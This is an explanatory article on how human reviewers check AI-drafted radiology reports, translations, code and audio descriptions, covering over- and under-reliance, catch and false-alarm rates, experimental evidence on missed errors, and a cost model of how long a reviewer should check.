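# Designing AI drafts so that human reviewers read them critically

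## What is a reviewer of an AI draft supposed to do?

AI systems now draft radiology reports, translations, computer code and letters, and a person usually has to check each draft before anyone uses it. This reviewer can accept, change or reject the draft. The arrangement, commonly called "human in the loop", only works if the reviewer notices when the draft is wrong, and reviewers often don't. Researchers have therefore tried changing the draft, the screen that displays it, or the order of the work, hoping that reviewers will find more errors without damaging correct text.

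For a chest X-ray that shows a little fluid around the patient's right lung, an AI system might draft three sentences: "Small left pleural effusion. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax." (An effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air in the same space.) The word "left" should be "right". The error is plausible because the patient's right side conventionally appears on the left of the image, and the sentence looks like thousands that radiologists have written themselves.

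Suppose an AI draft says that a chest image shows fluid at the base of the left lung and a heart of normal size, but the fluid is actually on the right. A careful reviewer works out from the image which side the fluid is on, changes "left" to "right", confirms that the heart is of normal size and leaves that sentence alone. The reviewer also looks for anything in the image that the draft leaves out. A careless reviewer reads the draft, glances at the image, sees fluid at the base of one lung and signs without checking which side it is on.

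### Review in radiology, translation and programming

Radiologists were checking other people's drafts long before AI wrote any. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a routine in which junior physicians study the images and write a first report, and a senior physician verifies, signs and releases it. The AI system in that study produces a draft in about three seconds, which a radiologist pastes into the reporting software and edits. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied a 12-hospital system in the United States where the draft appears directly in the template that the radiologist would otherwise fill by dictation.

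In *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, Palmer (2026) quotes the head of one company that makes drafting software, who says the radiologist moves from dictating the report to "just QA-ing, making edits, and reviewing statements". Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten of these models, told Palmer that they are weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, which is the weakness behind the misplaced effusion. As of June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised none of the chest X-ray drafting tools that Palmer covered, although practices were already using some of them in approved research. In late November, the company release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) still described Harrison.ai's drafting tool as investigational.

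Translators call this task post-editing. ISO (2017), the international standards body, defines it as editing and correcting machine translation output, and separates two levels. Full post-editing should produce a text comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing only has to make the text understandable. A clumsy but clear sentence is therefore an error only in full post-editing, so nobody can count a post-editor's errors without knowing which level was required. The work involves the source, the machine translation and the final version. A translator who skips the source will not notice that the machine has dropped a "not", because the translation still reads well without it. Post-editing is now common. According to survey figures collected in *The status of post-editing in the language industry*, more than 30% of professional translation businesses used machine translation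 in 2023, and more than half did in 2025.

A programmer reviewing a proposed change reads a "diff", which shows the lines the change adds and removes. The programmer also runs the automated tests, considers what the change was meant to achieve, and then approves it or sends it back with comments. A change can pass every test and still fail in a case that no test covers, such as an order with no items. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* notes that models increasingly generate tests as well as code. Passing such a test is weaker evidence that the code is correct, because the same misunderstanding may affect both.

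In all of these jobs the reviewer has to compare the draft with something outside it, such as the image, the source text or the purpose of the program, because reading only the draft is just proofreading.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and their causes

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, as the radiologist who signs "left" does. Under-reliance means rejecting or altering AI output that is right, as when a radiologist changes a correct "heart size normal" to "heart mildly enlarged". Under-reliance is also harmful, because a reviewer who dismisses a draft loses any findings in it that they would have missed on their own. In Harrison.ai's internal validation, which covered 14 kinds of finding, the company's drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working without help had missed.

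Both terms describe a result without specifying its cause. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition of it as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Another possible cause is anchoring, in which a first answer influences a person's later judgment even when they try to be independent. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a software score predicting that a defendant will reoffend. The judge still reads the case, but a high score makes the evidence that fits it easier to notice. Reviewers also miss errors for more ordinary reasons, such as not knowing enough about the subject.

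Reviewers can miss two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer keeps a false statement, like the effusion on the wrong side. In an error of omission, something is missing from the draft and nobody adds it. Suppose the same X-ray also showed a small nodule in the right lung and the draft did not mention it. A reviewer could check all three sentences, correct "left", and still send out a report without the nodule. Because an omission leaves no statement to check, the reviewer has to go through the image, the source text, or the program's requirements almost as if there were no draft.

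AI drafts omit findings often enough to matter. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, includes a large chest X-ray study in which readers noted missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. If a reviewer adds nothing to a draft, its omissions stay in the final report.

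Errors also differ in importance, and experts do not always agree on how important an error is. *RadMatch* (2026), a test of methods for scoring radiology reports, inserted errors into reports, all intended to be clinically significant, and had four radiologists mark what they found. The radiologists graded 71% of the false findings as insignificant, often because an added finding does the patient no harm. A simple count of errors found gives the same weight to naming the wrong side of the chest as to adding a harmless remark.

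### A worked example with 100 drafts

The catch rate is the share of the drafts' errors that the reviewer finds and fixes. A false alarm is a change or objection to something that was right. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 drafts, of which 20 have one error each and 80 have none. The reviewer fixes 12 of the faulty drafts and spoils 4 of the correct ones.

- The catch rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%.
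- The false-alarm rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%.
- The number of sound drafts goes from 80 to 80 − 4 + 12 = 88.

Twelve faulty drafts still go out, 8 with the AI's errors and 4 with errors the reviewer introduced. The reviewer fixed the AI's errors in 12 drafts, but because 4 drafts now have new errors, review reduced the number of faulty drafts by only 8.

The same calculation works for any mix of sound and flawed drafts. If *p* is the share of drafts with an error, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, review changes the share of sound drafts by *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*. Here that is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08. If the AI improves until only 2 drafts in 100 contain an error, and the reviewer's rates stay the same, the change is 0.012 − 0.049 = −0.037, a loss of nearly 4 sound drafts per hundred. So the better the drafts get, the more a reviewer's false alarms matter. The calculation overstates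 the harm in most real offices, because it counts every false alarm as a spoiled draft. Many false alarms only take up time, because they end in a query to a colleague or a new wording that is just as correct.

It is tempting to judge reviewers by how often they accept a draft unchanged. The table compares four reviewers of the same 100 drafts.

| Reviewer | Accepted unchanged | Errors repaired | Sound drafts spoiled | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sound drafts at the end |
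|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 80 |
| A (the example above) | 84 | 12 | 4 | 60% | 5% | 88 |
| B | 70 | 12 | 18 | 60% | 22.5% | 74 |
| C | 84 | 6 | 10 | 30% | 12.5% | 76 |

Reviewer B accepts far fewer drafts than A and so looks more critical, but finds no more errors and leaves the batch worse than if no one had reviewed it. Reviewer C accepts the same number of drafts as A but catches half as many errors. A warning banner that makes everyone more suspicious could make a reviewer like A behave like B, and a manager who looked only at acceptance figures would count that as a success.

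This is a practical problem because software records acceptance most easily. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists edits, overrides, acceptances and rejections among the evidence that human review produces. Such logs show what reviewers did, but calculating a catch rate also requires someone to establish independently which drafts were wrong. Huang and colleagues found that radiologists made a median of 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays. Because those figures mix corrected errors with changes of style, the team also had other radiologists grade a sample of final reports without knowing which ones had started as AI drafts. This measures the quality of the finished report, which is what matters to the patient, but not the share of the AI's errors that the radiologists caught.

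### Why institutions ask for human review

Institutions mostly ask for review because they expect errors in the drafts and want someone to catch them before they do harm. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, describes clinicians as moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer and becoming the "final filter". ISO reasoned in a 2017 standard that translation quality still depended on the post-editor because no machine translation system matched human translation. This was before today's language models, and ISO has since listed the standard for revision. Nonbinding FDA guidance sets a similar expectation. According to AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, one example is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary, which a health professional should review, revise and finalise.

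The current text of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias, and to disregard, override or reverse that output. Legislators have postponed these duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, they apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

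Awareness is a modest requirement, since a radiologist can know all about automation bias and still sign off on "left". Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, and it prescribes a checking procedure only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match, with some exceptions for police and border work. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, reads the duty more broadly and tells hospitals to train staff neither to dismiss the AI by reflex nor to accept it blindly, which covers both columns of the table.

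Scholars have asked what a person needs before oversight can work at all. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions, which fit the radiologist with the X-ray quite well:

- Causal power: the radiologist can change the report, and the change reaches the treating doctor.
- Epistemic access: the radiologist has the image, and knows enough to see that the fluid is on the right.
- Self-control: the radiologist is able to pay attention and act on a decision, which exhaustion or a very dull task can prevent.
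- Fitting intentions: the radiologist wants to find errors, and not just to clear the queue.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who say that reviewers need knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it, practical ability to intervene, and time. Time may be the hardest of these for hospitals to grant, because they buy drafting software to save it. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) argues that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from really questioning the output, and that this is one reason human review in healthcare is closer to symbolic reassurance than to protection.

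Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish levels of ambition for review. At one level, people detect the AI's errors and decide whether to override it. At a more demanding level, which they call synergy, people correct the wrong outputs and trust the right ones, so that person and AI together do better than either alone. They warn that oversight can itself introduce errors, as it did in 4 of the 100 drafts. With 88 sound drafts against 80, Reviewer A and the AI together did better than the AI alone. To tell whether they achieved synergy, we would also need to know how many of the 100 drafts would have been sound if A had written them all from scratch, which the example doesn't give.

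### What designers can change

A mark is a highlight, colour or rating that shows the reviewer where the draft may be wrong, such as shading on the word "left". In a judgment-first workflow, the radiologist records a view of the X-ray before seeing the AI's draft. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can accept an answer. Some interfaces prompt reviewers to give a reason for accepting or changing the AI's text. Other designs make the draft easier to check, for example by linking each sentence to the part of the image or source text that supports it. Some organisations plant errors in drafts to test or maintain the reviewer's attention.

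## How many errors in AI drafts do reviewers miss?

In published experiments, reviewers have missed from about half to more than nine-tenths of the errors in AI output. In most of these experiments, the AI suggested an answer, such as a diagnosis or the outline of a suspicious spot on a mammogram, and people then recorded their own conclusion. Few gave people a complete draft to edit, which is a different task because a draft contains many statements and the reviewer has to decide which to check.

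Some of these misses would have happened anyway. Radiologists working alone also overlook cancers, so the harm done by a wrong suggestion is how much more people miss with it than without it. Not every experiment measures how much people miss without the suggestion.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In July 2026, Taib, Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published an eye-tracking experiment in the journal *Radiology*. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 screening mammograms on their own and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and outlined those that scored 10 or more. It missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 cancer cases and wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 healthy ones. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*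 that the researchers deliberately included many cases the AI got wrong, so we shouldn't expect a tool in daily use to be wrong this often.

The tool failed to outline 14 cancers, which is equivalent to omissions in a draft. Readers found a median of 71% of these cancers (10 of the 14) without the AI, but only 39% (5 or 6) with it.

False flags did less damage. On the 14 healthy cases that the tool flagged, median specificity (the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly passes) rose from 21% to 39%. On one healthy mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region when working alone, but only two did when shown three AI prompts. Readers may have taken the prompts' low scores (35, 35 and 10) as a sign of low suspicion.

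A growing reluctance to call women back could also explain these numbers. Everyone worked without the AI first, and if readers had become more reluctant by the second round, they would have found fewer cancers and passed more healthy cases, which is the pattern here. The gaze data count against this explanation. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib as saying that the readers' visual search changed only when the AI was wrong. A general reluctance should not have depended on whether the AI was right.

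The changes in gaze were small. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Over 25 seconds, the median reading time for cases with no prompts, the difference is less than one fixation. Fixations were also slightly shorter with wrong prompts, 0.54 seconds rather than 0.56, although AuntMinnie reports this for the missed cancers and Hall for the false flags. Taib interprets the results on missed cancers as "reduced search effort". The fixation rate doesn't show whether readers never looked at the cancer or looked at it and dismissed it, and these two errors call for different remedies.

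The researchers want developers to reduce the number of cancers the tool misses, but they warn against doing so by adding prompts. Readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts, nine seconds longer than on cases with none. The experiment had only ten readers, who knew mammography well but had little experience with AI, and it tested one company's software.

Before this, the usual benchmark was a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to give the supposed product some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

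| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist typically rated two or three correctly and a very experienced one five or six. Even the most experienced group got more than half wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm, because it also includes any help the radiologists got from the right suggestions. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary practice.

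### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Written suggestions may be harder to check than an outline on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases, but nobody had to use the advice.

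Three physicians who didn't know which group they were marking scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence offered and the next steps proposed. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the sound advice was equally useful to both groups, the difference on those cases must have been about twice as large. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice.

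It is tempting to conclude that training doesn't protect doctors, but the trial can't tell us that. As Sánchez notes, it had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented an even larger drop. It also had no group working without AI. A physician who ignored all the flawed advice and reasoned exactly as usual could still have scored below a colleague who was receiving correct answers. Some of the 14 points may therefore be the loss of good advice and not the effect of bad advice. (Qazi and colleagues have since tried a behavioural nudge on 72 AI-trained physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

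This may be why another experiment seems to contradict the trial. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when an AI gave them bad advice with a convincing rationale. Laypeople in the same study followed the AI, and with explanations from a language model, their accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. If physicians fall back on their own knowledge when the advice looks wrong, they will do about as well as they would alone, but worse than physicians who received correct advice.

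### Errors in complete drafts

Reviewing a complete radiology draft is closer to the job that hospitals are now creating, but there is less evidence on it. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one certified radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans. For about half of the reports, they edited a draft that the researchers had made with GPT-4 from the original radiologist's findings. For the others, they edited a standard template that describes every organ as normal until the reader changes the text. The researchers planted one to three errors, including false and missing findings, in the drafts for half of the scans. They also highlighted every abnormal finding in the drafts, true or false.

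The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 with drafts. An experienced radiologist who checked the signed reports found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts and 0.38 with templates, or about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. The difference isn't statistically significant, and with so few errors the experiment could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. Acosta and colleagues call the results promising. Four of them, including the senior author, work part-time for the company a2z Radiology AI.

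The experiment doesn't give a catch rate for the planted errors, but it allows a rough bound. If about 15 of the 30 drafts contained errors, there were at least 15 planted errors, and only about 8 significant errors of any origin remained in the final reports. Readers would then have repaired nearly half of the planted errors or more, provided that all of them were serious enough to count. They may not have been, since the radiologists in *RadMatch* graded most of the false findings they saw as insignificant. The comparison also favors the AI, because the template is itself a kind of draft. A reader who overlooks a nodule leaves a false "no mass" in the report whether it began as a template or an AI draft.

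The most detailed count of what editors miss comes from outside medicine, in a study of audio description, which is spoken narration of a video for people who are blind or have low vision. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people who had never written audio description to describe one video from scratch and edit AI drafts for four others. Each video was about two minutes long. Two of the drafts were rough, produced from a bare instruction to describe the scene. The other two were better, produced by a system that also used professional guidelines and the context of the video. Editing took about 14 minutes on average for the better drafts and 31 for the rough ones, compared with 38 for writing from scratch.

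The better drafts still contained errors, and most people kept them. In an origami lesson, the draft told the listener to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90 degrees, and one of 13 editors corrected it. In a neuroscience lesson, the draft said a circle was around the centre of the whole neuron when it was around the centre of one section, and two of 15 editors revised the sentence. About 90% of editors missed each error, but the researchers chose to discuss these two subtle errors because so few people had noticed them. Participants did correct another error in the origami draft, which called a horizontal fold diagonal.

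An omission in the AI drafts for a cooking video is more informative because it has a comparison group. The video clearly displayed "1/2 tsp baking powder", but both drafts left it out.

| Starting point | People who included the baking powder |
|---|---|
| No draft | 14 of 16 |
| Better AI draft | 5 of 8 |
| Rough AI draft | 1 of 6 |

People writing from scratch nearly always noticed the instruction, so it wasn't hard to see. With groups this small, chance could explain the gap between them and the people with the better draft, but the result for the rough draft is much harder to explain that way. Do and colleagues suggest that people with the rough draft were too busy repairing its other problems. Those visible problems seem to have taken up the attention reviewers needed to notice the omission, rather than making them more alert.

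The editors also introduced mistakes. The better draft for the cooking video mentioned chili sauce, a detail from the video's YouTube description, which the editors couldn't see. The video showed only a red sauce, and one editor changed the chili sauce to ketchup. In another video, a participant added an action that the draft had missed but kept the draft's "the woman" for Rapunzel, which shows that an editor can improve a passage while staying anchored to its wording.

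All 30 participants were novices, and a professional would probably catch more. Similar counts for professional translators seem to be lacking. In their summary of research on post-editing, Do and colleagues report that editors risk accepting flawed machine output or changing it only lightly. They list mostly measures of effort, such as the time taken or the amount of text changed, and neither measures how many of the machine's errors the translator found.

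There also seem to be no comparable miss rates for programmers reviewing AI-written code. To measure one, researchers would have to give programmers changes with known defects, let them run the tests as they normally would, and count the defects they report before approving. The figures from mammography are a poor substitute because a programmer can run the code and see what happens, while a radiologist has no such test for a shadow on an image.

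### Reviewers who overturn the AI

Some evidence suggests the opposite, that reviewers are harder on AI than on their colleagues. Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) recreated this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either one of five radiologists or a commercial AI system. Four other radiologists then read every case with the first reader's marks on the image, and could confirm them, dismiss them or add their own. The AI's marks looked the same as the radiologists', and the researchers randomly chose whether to reveal their source.

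Counting each breast separately, this produced 1,760 second readings. Human and AI first readers are combined in these figures.

| First reading | Total | Right after the second reading | Wrong after the second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 | 32 |
| Flagged a healthy breast | 394 | 193 | 201 |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 303 | 13 |
| Passed a healthy breast | 998 | 943 | 55 |

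The second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors, a catch rate of 48%, and wrongly changed 68 of 1,314 correct readings, a false-alarm rate of 5%. These rates are close to Reviewer A's in the worked example, though the catch rate is somewhat lower. The share of correct readings rose from 75% to 83%. The second readers caught 38% of missed cancers and 49% of false flags. As with the baking powder, a reviewer is less likely to correct an omission than an error that appears in the draft.

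Sossavi and colleagues compared cases in which the first reading was equally right or wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first as when a colleague had, mostly because second readers dismissed the AI's false flags. Second readers also corrected errors more often when they knew who or what had read first, in 19.1% of cases compared with 13.6% when they didn't.

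Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the AI flagged so many more healthy breasts that the extra scrutiny couldn't make up for it. The scrutiny also had a downside, since the AI had correctly found all 13 cancers that second readers dismissed. Dismissing correct AI findings is under-reliance, and in a screening programme it could leave a woman's cancer untreated.

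The doubled odds need to be read with caution. Before they started, the second readers received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which few reviewers get in practice. The AI's errors may also have been easier to recognise. Second readers rejected 63% of its false flags on large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses. If radiologists rarely flag such deposits by mistake, some of the apparent suspicion of AI is due to its errors being easier to spot. At least one author is also affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI.

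A second piece of contrary evidence is the AI ECHO INSIGHT trial, presented at the American Heart Association's conference in November 2026. Cardiologists reviewed AI-written and human-written draft interpretations of echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart. *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that they made substantial changes to 50.6% of the AI drafts and 49.7% of the human ones. If they had been approving the AI drafts uncritically, we would expect them to have changed those drafts less often.

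These are edit rates, though, and like all acceptance figures they don't show how many errors reviewers missed. Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who wasn't involved in the trial, told Medical News Today that it had no independent measure of accuracy, only how often cardiologists changed an interpretation they had already seen. If the AI drafts contained more errors than the human ones and cardiologists changed both equally often, they missed more of the AI's errors. Tadwalkar also said that the AI did less well on aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, where underestimating the severity can delay a valve replacement. The trial counted a change to any one of 15 measurements as substantial, so correcting such an underestimate counts the same in the headline percentages as correcting a much less important mistake.

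The trial is also weaker evidence about attitudes to AI than it might seem. Buzby (2026) reports in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* that the cardiologists could not distinguish the AI drafts from the human ones, so they can't have been especially trusting or suspicious of the AI drafts. The halved reading time in the title comes from comparing AI drafts, at 4.6 minutes, with reports written without AI, at 8.5 minutes. Tadwalkar pointed out that cardiologists usually start from a draft by a sonographer, the specialist who performs the scan. Reviewing a sonographer's draft took 282 seconds, and reviewing an AI draft took 274.

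### Is the problem specific to AI?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong advice misleads people whatever its source. If they are right, a junior doctor's mistaken note might have misled the physicians in these experiments just as badly, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for much of what the experiments measured.

The trial by Qazi and colleagues can't resolve this objection, because both of its groups received advice from ChatGPT. Resolving it would require a control group that received the same flawed recommendations attributed to a human specialist. If that group did as badly as the group that knew the advice came from an AI, the cause would be the wrong advice itself. If it did better, something about the AI label would be adding to the harm. Another group with no advice would show how often physicians get these cases wrong on their own.

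*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which radiologists and doctors in internal and emergency medicine read chest X-rays that came with diagnostic advice. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a fellow radiologist. Wrong advice misled every group of physicians under either label, even though the radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it. Sánchez takes a result of this kind to mean that over-reliance reflects how clinicians take advice when they are uncertain.

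In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made the same comparison in education. They gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as either human or AI-generated, and varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient. Experts might be quicker to raise a harsh AI score than to lower a lenient one, because they sympathise with the student. If researchers tested only harsh scores, they could mistake that sympathy for a general distrust of AI.

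So far the objection holds up fairly well. In the chest X-ray experiment, people were equally vulnerable to wrong advice from either source, and Sossavi and colleagues found that radiologists were less willing to accept errors from an AI than from a colleague. Neither study found the special deference to machines that the term "automation bias" suggests.

However, experiments that change only the label test only the effect of what people believe about the source. Someone who has signed several hundred good AI drafts in a row may come to trust the next one for reasons that have little to do with its "AI" label, and a single session with a handful of cases can't recreate that. The experiments also used short pieces of advice, marks on an image or a single score, so we don't yet know whether reviewers would treat a full report differently if they thought a colleague had written it.

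For hospitals, the objection matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the harm. A radiologist who signs off on the wrong lung makes the same mistake, and harms the patient just as much, whether software or a trainee wrote the draft. But if any wrong first answer sways reviewers, teaching them to distrust AI will not be enough, and it could lead them to dismiss more of the cancers that the AI has correctly found.

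## Why do reviewers stop reading closely?

There are four main explanations. Reviewers may be biased towards whatever they read first. They may be saving effort on checks that seem unlikely to find anything. They may overlook errors because errors are rare. Or they may be tired from the working day and rewarded for speed. All four could apply to the same reviewer at the same time, but they lead to different predictions.

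| Explanation | Reviewers should miss more when | Misses should fall if |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | the draft reads smoothly, or they see it before forming a view | they form a view first |
| Saving effort | checking is slow, or errors seem unlikely or harmless | checking gets quicker, or they learn the true error rate |
| Rarity | few drafts contain errors | errors become more common |
| Fatigue and incentives | they have approved many drafts, or earn more by approving faster | they rest, or their employer rewards careful checking |

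### Bias towards the draft

Anchoring and automation bias would both make a reviewer too ready to accept "small left pleural effusion", and fluent writing may make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style or citations as a sign that a text was accurate. Experienced programmers similarly assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. A junior doctor who is unsure may write hesitantly, which warns the senior doctor to look again, but a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

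Mitchell and colleagues connect this to dual-process theory, which holds that people make routine decisions quickly and automatically, while slow, deliberate reasoning takes effort. People don't easily switch between the two in the middle of a task. A radiologist who has just signed thirty ordinary reports is probably still working quickly when the thirty-first needs slow reading.

Reviewers may stop reading closely because they trust the draft too much or because they have decided that checking isn't worth the time. These explanations are hard to distinguish by observation, since both kinds of reviewer sign quickly. But if excessive trust were the whole explanation, reviewers would keep missing errors even when the errors had serious consequences and were easy to check.

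### Saving effort

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible reviewer should spend on a draft. The mathematics comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and that finding an error takes *κ* minutes on average. The chance that the reviewer finds it within *V* minutes is then

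1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*).

This curve describes a reviewer who searches steadily with no idea where the errors might be. If *κ* is 5, the reviewer finds 63% of the errors in the first five minutes and 63% of the rest in the next five.

Repairing an error takes *R* minutes. An error that the reviewer misses costs *c* minutes later, often for someone else. The expected total for a draft is therefore

*V* + *qR*(1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*)) + *qc* exp(−*V*/*κ*).

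One more minute of checking costs a minute. If it turns up an error it saves *c* − *R* minutes, and the chance of that is about (*q*/*κ*) exp(−*V*/*κ*). The reviewer should continue as long as the expected saving is more than a minute:

*q*(*c* − *R*)/*κ* × exp(−*V*/*κ*) > 1.

At the start *V* is zero and the exponential equals 1, so checking is worth starting only if *q* is above *κ*/(*c* − *R*), a threshold Lijo calls *q*†. Above it, the best checking time is *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†), and the share of drafts that go out with an error is *q*†.

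Suppose *κ* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 minutes, so that a missed error adds ten hours of later work. The threshold is then 5/590, or 0.85%. Suppose also that 10% of drafts contain an error.

- A reviewer who knows this checks each draft for about 12 minutes, catches 92% of the errors and lets through 0.85% of drafts with an error.
- A reviewer who believes the rate is 1% checks for about 50 seconds, catches 15% of the errors and lets through 8.5% of drafts with an error.

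The trusting reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses about 46 minutes later to the extra errors, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. The reviewer has made a sensible choice based on a false belief about the error rate, though an observer might call it automation bias. Telling the reviewer the true error rate might correct that belief, but a warning to "be critical" wouldn't.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

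- A draft has at most one error that matters.
- The chance of finding it follows the curve above.
- A repaired draft is sound, and the reviewer raises no false alarms.
- The reviewer wants to minimise total time, including the time that errors cost other people.
- The reviewer decides in advance how long to check, and reads the whole draft instead of stopping at the first error.

Even without the particular curve, a reviewer who trusts the AI too much will never check longer or let fewer errors through than one who knows the true error rate. The exact figures do depend on the curve. The assumption about other people's time is probably the least realistic, since many reviewers never see the damage a missed error does.

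Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers, not on people. One model checked short financial briefs that another had drafted, and could look up the correct figures. Its instructions gave the cost of each lookup and of a missed error. In one comparison, the reviewer let no errors through in 40 drafts when it knew that 30% of them contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told it the rate was only 3%, it looked up nothing for 29 of the 40 drafts and let nine errors through. It corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so the extra misses came entirely from looking less. These results describe one AI system whose instructions stated the costs. A radiologist has no such instructions and may not weigh costs this way at all, although Lijo also cites a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people did weigh the effort of checking against the stakes.

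### Checking is cheaper for the person who did the work

The average time to find an error, *κ*, depends on the reviewer as well as the draft. At Bergens Tidende, a regional newspaper in Norway, an AI system writes a short version of each story. The reporter who wrote the story checks the short version, and then an editor does. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026), the newspaper's development editor, Jan Stian Vold, estimates that a reporter who knows the story needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the short version, compared with three to five minutes to write it by hand. The editor's check adds a minute or two.

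Vold guessed that one in ten short versions needs fixing, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the most important point, in the reporter's view, is missing. Such an omission should be easier for a reporter to spot than the missing baking powder was for the audio describers, because the reporter already knows the story.

According to the formula, if *κ* falls from 5 minutes to 1 and everything else stays the same, a reviewer who knows that 10% of drafts are faulty should check each draft for about 4 minutes instead of 12, and will miss errors in 0.17% of all drafts instead of 0.85%.

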